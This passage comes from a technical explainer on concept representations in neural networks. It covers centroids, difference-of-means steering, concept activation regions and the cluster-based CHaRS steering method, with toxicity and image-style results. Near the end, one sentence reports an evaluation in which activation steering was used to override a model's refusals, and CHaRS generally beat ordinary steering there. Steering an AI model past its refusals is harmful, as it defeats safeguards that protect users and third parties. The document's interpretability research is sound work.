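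Filtering out discordant instruction pairs helped in only a few cases in the small pilot, and it could help or hurt the same concept depending on the model. For the concept "hallucinating", it raised the score by 3.19 points on Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 3 27B, the filter removed a different set of pairs and lowered the score by 1.34 points, apparently because the larger model could use the variety in the examples. The filtered average is still a single vector, so these results don't show whether several vectors would do better.

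The study also measured whether a concept's direction depends on the question the model is answering. It calls this measure granularity:

$$G=\frac{\text{average cosine between differences from the same question}}{\text{average cosine between all differences}}.$$

To see what a value means, suppose every question belongs to one of two subtypes whose directions are at right angles, with shares $p$ and $1-p$, and that all the differences are equally noisy. Then

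$$G=\frac{1}{p^2+(1-p)^2},$$

which is 2 for an even split. The measured values ranged from 0.73 to 1.30, and 1.30 corresponds to a minority subtype of about 13%. By this calculation, none of the 20 concepts looks like an even mixture of unrelated subtypes. The ratio can understate the problem, though. Differences from different questions can share an instruction pair, which makes them more alike, while those from the same question never do. (This is also how $G$ can fall below 1.)

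Steering tended to work less well for concepts with higher granularity, with a correlation of −0.46 between granularity and the best score. Reweighting the instruction pairs in the average hardly helped. If the direction varies with the question, no choice of weights can produce one vector that suits every question.

### Classes with a label

Some of the best evidence for centroids comes from categories labeled in standard datasets. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) assigned each input to the class whose centroid, scaled to length 1, had the largest dot product with the input's activation. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes of photographs, this rule was right 85.5% of the time with activations from the vision model DINOv3 7B, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Across image, language and audio models, the rule's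 accuracy closely followed that of a trained linear classifier.

The spread of a class was a poor guide to whether its centroid worked. Among 89 classes with nearly the same spread, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. Avidan and colleagues randomly rotated the members of each class around their centroid. This left the spread and the centroids unchanged, but accuracy rose to 100%. The errors therefore came from the direction in which members varied, often towards the centroids of a few similar classes. In a language model, for example, the activations for "cookie" varied towards "food" and "delicious". A class that forms a single elongated cloud can produce such errors, so they aren't evidence that the class has subtypes.

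An older comparison with human judgements also favoured averages. *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (2017) described how to use a network's activations in psychological models, with a category's average activation as its prototype. *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019) applied this method to more than 500,000 human categorisations of 10,000 photographs in ten categories. With activations from two image classifiers, prototype models predicted people's choices better than exemplar models, the reverse of the usual laboratory result. Neither kind of model predicted well with activations from a network trained without labels. The prototype models' success may therefore depend as much on how the networks were trained as on how people categorise.

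### Why training pulls a class towards its mean

In a typical classifier, the last layer gives class $k$ the score $w_k\cdot h+b_k$, and training tries to minimise the loss

$$\ell_k(h)=\log\sum_j e^{w_j\cdot h+b_j}-(w_k\cdot h+b_k)$$

for examples of class $k$. This function is convex in $h$, meaning that it curves upwards or is flat in every direction. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is never greater than the average of the function, so

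$$\ell_k(\mu_k)\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_k(h_i).$$

If the last layer stayed fixed and every member of the class moved to the class mean, the loss would stay the same or fall. Training therefore favors removing variation within a class when that variation affects the scores.

Late in supervised training, the variation within each class can shrink almost to nothing while the class means spread out evenly, a pattern called neural collapse. Avidan and colleagues note that modern pretrained models usually keep substantial variation, because their training often stops earlier or doesn't use labels. Centroids also work well with DINOv3, which learned without labels, so labels aren't the only possible reason for classes to be compact.

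In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on images in which random noise had replaced most of the pixels. With 80% of the pixels replaced, the networks still classified clean images with about 70% accuracy or more on three ten-class datasets. They also derived that a very wide network trained on almost pure noise learns, apart from random fluctuations, to compare a new image with the average clean image of each class. Each training image contains so little information that only the averages stand out from the noise. Few networks are trained on such data, and these centroids are averages of images, not of activations, but the derivation shows that a network can learn to use class means without being designed to.

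None of this applies directly to a concept the network was never trained to label. *Concept Activation Regions*, by Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar, gives the example of a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Training pulls tigers towards the tiger mean and zebras towards the zebra mean, but nothing pulls the two together as "striped". Better training can divide the concept more clearly.

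Whether a direction can still detect stripes depends on where the class means lie. If they lie at the corners of a square, with tigers opposite zebras, the concept is an exclusive or, and no flat boundary separates striped from unstriped animals. Under full neural collapse, the four class means lie at the corners of a tetrahedron, which needs three dimensions. If they are scaled to length 1, any two have a dot product of $-1/3$. The difference of means between striped and unstriped animals then gives every tiger and zebra a score of $2/3$ and every lion and cow a score of $-2/3$. This direction separates the two groups perfectly, even though the centroid of the striped animals lies halfway between the tigers and the zebras, where there are no animals.

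The problem is different for a concept that varies within classes. If some tigers in the training photos are standing in snow and others aren't, any effect of the snow on the class scores tends to increase the loss, so the network may keep little information about snow for any method to find.

### A balanced average, or several

If the tests reveal a neglected subtype, the simplest repair is to average each subtype separately and then average those means with equal weights. In the 90/10 example, this changes the difference of means from $(1.8,\ 0.2)$ to $(1,1)$, so both subtypes get the same score.

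Equal weights also help with the invented complaints, where the original direction had an AUC of only 0.25 for sarcastic chat messages. Weighting the four groups equally changes the direction from $(3.2,\ 0.8)$ to $(2,2)$ on dissatisfaction and sarcasm. Ignoring sampling error, the AUC for sarcastic chats rises to 0.84, while the AUC for direct complaints falls from 0.997 to 0.98. A trained classifier could do better by using a weight of 2 on dissatisfaction and 3 on sarcasm.

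Equal weights can't help if the subtypes have no direction in common. The analyst can then keep one centroid for each cluster, and classify a new activation by the nearest centroid or by its total similarity to all of them, as cluster models in psychology do. With one centroid at each corner, the square of tigers, lions, cows and zebras becomes easy. The extra centroids are less accurate, however. If $n$ examples fall into $K$ equal clusters with a total variance of $V$ each, the expected squared error of each centroid is

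$$\frac{KV}{n}.$$

For 200 examples that vary with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 400 dimensions, a single centroid is typically about 1.4 units from its true position. With four clusters of 50, each centroid is about 2.8 units off. Splitting is worthwhile only if the clusters are far enough apart to make up for this larger error.

### Concept activation regions

Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a region. They assume a concept is "smooth" in activation space, meaning that nearby points in a densely populated part of the space should either all have the concept or all lack it. Examples of the concept may then form any number of clusters, as long as non-examples don't fill the same parts of the space.

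To find the region, they use a kernel $\kappa$, a similarity function that falls with distance. The concept density at $h$ is the average similarity to the examples minus the average similarity to the non-examples:

$$\rho(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\kappa(h,h_i^+)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\kappa(h,h_i^-).$$

Replacing the kernel with a dot product would give the score from the difference of means. With a nonlinear kernel, as in exemplar models, the density can be high around several separate clusters. For example, on the exclusive-or square centred on the origin, the kernel $\kappa=e^{-\|h-h'\|^2/2}$ gives a density of 0.37 at each member, −0.37 at each non-member and zero at the centre.

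Computing the density means comparing each new activation with every stored example. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore train a support vector classifier, which uses the same kernel but typically keeps only some of the examples. The concept activation region is the part of the space where this classifier predicts that the concept is present.

Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on handwritten digits, heartbeats and photographs of birds, with 200 examples and 200 non-examples per concept. Overall, the regions recognised concepts in new data considerably more accurately than a linear classifier did, and the advantage was larger in later layers. They suggest that a flat boundary is easier to find in early layers because those layers have more dimensions. A curved boundary isn't always necessary, though. For a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, they used a linear kernel,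 which gives a flat boundary, and recognised each of five cancer grades with 90% to 100% accuracy, although the network had never received the grades.

A region has no single direction, so the TCAV score no longer applies. Its replacement, the TCAR score, is the share of a class's inputs whose activations lie in the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the share of each class that has the concept according to human labels. The correlation was 1.00 for TCAR and 0.60 for TCAV on the digits, 0.99 and 0.74 on the heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on the birds.

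This comparison favours TCAR because the two scores measure different things. TCAR estimates how often a concept occurs in a class, while TCAV estimates whether more of the concept would raise the class score. Suppose a network represents green backgrounds but doesn't use them to recognise cows. If most cows are standing on grass, a high TCAR score for "green" would be correct, but it wouldn't show that green affects the network's prediction. A region is therefore a good replacement when the goal is to detect a concept, but only a partial one when the goal is to explain the prediction.

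### Shifts that depend on the input

*Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a steering method called CHaRS. It builds on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another while keeping a chosen total, such as the squared distance moved, as small as possible. If the source and target are Gaussians with the same covariance, so that they differ only in location, the best map under squared distance adds the difference of means to every point, as ordinary steering does. If the target were twice as wide, the best map would also have to stretch the data.

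CHaRS assumes that each side is a mixture of several clusters:

1. Use k-means to divide the source activations (toxic text, say) into $K$ clusters with centroids $a_1,\dots,a_K$, and the target activations (neutral text) into $K$ clusters with centroids $b_1,\dots,b_K$.
2. Match the clusters. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of the data that goes from source cluster $i$ to target cluster $j$. Choose the shares to make $\sum_{ij}P_{ij}\|a_i-b_j\|^2$ small, given the sizes of the clusters. An extra term makes the matching softer, so that one cluster can go to several others.
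3. For a new activation $h$, weight the shifts $b_j-a_i$ by these shares and by how close $h$ is to each source centroid.

The steered activation is

$$h'=h+\beta\,\frac{\sum_{ij}P_{ij}\,k(h,a_i)\,(b_j-a_i)}{\sum_{ij}P_{ij}\,k(h,a_i)},\qquad k(h,a_i)=e^{-\|h-a_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

With one cluster on each side, this is ordinary steering. It also becomes ordinary steering when $\sigma$ is very large, because the source clusters are then weighted only by their size. Manifold steering and Curveball steering also let the shift depend on the starting point, but they model a curve instead of clusters.

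Suppose the source has two equal clusters at $(0,0)$ and $(10,0)$, and the target has two equal clusters at $(0,2)$ and $(10,-2)$. Both overall centroids are at $(5,0)$, so the difference of means is zero and ordinary steering does nothing. Matching each source cluster with the nearest target cluster gives the shifts $(0,2)$ and $(0,-2)$, which move each source cluster onto its match.

CHaRS applies a weakened version of these shifts, a compromise between the clusters that leans towards the right shift. Abdullaev and colleagues base $\sigma$ on the median squared distance from $h$ to the source centroids, to avoid overconfident weights in high dimensions. If $\sigma^2$ equals that median, an activation at $(0,0)$ gives its own cluster a weight of 73% and the other 27%, so it moves up by 0.92 instead of 2. With two equal clusters, 73% is the maximum, however far apart they are. If the two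 clusters are 20 units apart in 400 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, a typical member would give its own cluster only 58%.

The matching also doesn't take meaning into account. It tends to pair nearby clusters, which is sensible if the nearest neutral text is about the same subject as the toxic text. If it isn't, the shift may change the subject along with the tone.

### Results for toxicity and image style

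Abdullaev and colleagues tested CHaRS on 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. They compared it with Linear-AcT, an earlier method that learns a shift and a rescaling for each layer. They measured the percentage of toxic outputs in two ways, with a trained classifier and with a language model as judge.

| Model | Classifier, no steering | Classifier, Linear-AcT | Classifier, CHaRS | Judge, no steering | Judge, Linear-AcT | Judge, CHaRS |
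|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.93 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 10.77 | 4.60 | 3.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.80 | 1.93 | 1.23 | 14.60 | 7.73 | 4.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.43 | 1.80 | 1.03 | 10.27 | 6.10 | 4.97 |

CHaRS produced less toxic output in every comparison. For Gemma, the difference measured by the classifier was between one and two outputs in a thousand, which is within the variation between runs. The figures also show a small loss of general ability, although Abdullaev and colleagues report none. With CHaRS, the models predicted Wikipedia text slightly less well than with Linear-AcT, and their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points lower.

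In the image tests, Abdullaev and colleagues steered FLUX.1, which generates pictures from text, towards a cyberpunk or a sketch style. They estimated the shifts from 512 captions with and without style words. CHaRS produced the cyberpunk style at a lower steering strength than Linear-AcT did, and its pictures stayed closer to their captions. In one example, the horses in the caption became cars in the picture, which they count as keeping the meaning because both are means of transport.

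Forty-four people also compared pairs of images. They chose CHaRS as the better match for the sketch style 78.9% of the time and for the content of those images 63.1% of the time. For cyberpunk, the figures were 54.3% for style and 59.8% for content. With a standard deviation of 3.4 points, the preference on cyberpunk style could easily be chance, but the preference on sketches is large.

These results show that a shift that depends on the input can work better than applying the same linear map to every input. They are weaker evidence that toxicity or a drawing style has subtypes. Neither test included CHaRS with a single cluster, which would have isolated the effect of clustering. Dividing one curved cloud into pieces could also help, even if the concept had no subtypes. In a separate evaluation of whether steering can override a model's refusals, CHaRS generally beat ordinary steering,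 but its success did not clearly rise or fall with the number of clusters.

### What the replacements cost

With no clear trend to guide the choice of how many clusters to use, the analyst has to try several numbers and set aside extra examples to check the best one, which leaves fewer examples for estimating the centroids.

Each cluster also gets only part of the data, which is why Abdullaev and colleagues avoid estimating a separate shape for each one. When they allowed each cluster its own variance in every dimension, the results didn't improve, possibly because there were too few examples.

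K-means will divide even a single round cloud of points, so its clusters may not correspond to anything an analyst can name. Abdullaev and colleagues could describe some of their clusters after reading the members, but people are good at finding a theme in almost any list. A fairer test would be to repeat the clustering on a different half of the data and check whether a second person can sort new examples into the named groups.

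The explanation also becomes harder to state. "Moving along this direction makes the model more polite" is a short, testable claim. With five clusters on each side ($K=5$), CHaRS has 25 possible shifts, and the one it applies changes with every token. These shifts differ from their average along at most $2K-2$ directions, which is eight in this case. Abdullaev and colleagues found that a version keeping only the most important of these directions reduced toxicity about as well as the full method. But even eight directions are hard to summarise when their weights change from token to token.

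### Choosing by job and by test result

The table lists the simplest reasonable choice for each combination of test result and job.

| What the tests show | To describe | To detect | To steer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One compact group | The centroid | The difference of means | The difference of means |
| Several groups with a common direction | A centroid for each group | An average with equal weights for the groups, or a trained linear classifier | One vector, checked on each group |
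| Several groups without a common direction | A centroid for each group | Several centroids or a concept activation region | A separate shift for each group, or CHaRS |
| A ring or curve | Several points along it | A linear classifier or a region, whichever does better on new data | A path along the curve |
| A direction that reverses between contexts | A centroid for each context | A separate detector for each context | A separate vector for each context |
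| The best members are extreme | The ideal | The difference of means | The difference of means |

To use separate detectors or vectors, the analyst needs a reliable way to tell which group or context a new input belongs to. If the direction reverses between contexts and a classifier assigns 20% of inputs to the wrong context, 20% of the steering shifts will point the wrong way.

The analyst should adopt a replacement only if it beats the average on examples not used to choose it, and should separately score the group that the average represented poorly. If the replacement's advantage is smaller than the variation between random splits of the data, the analyst should keep the average and note which members it doesn't represent.
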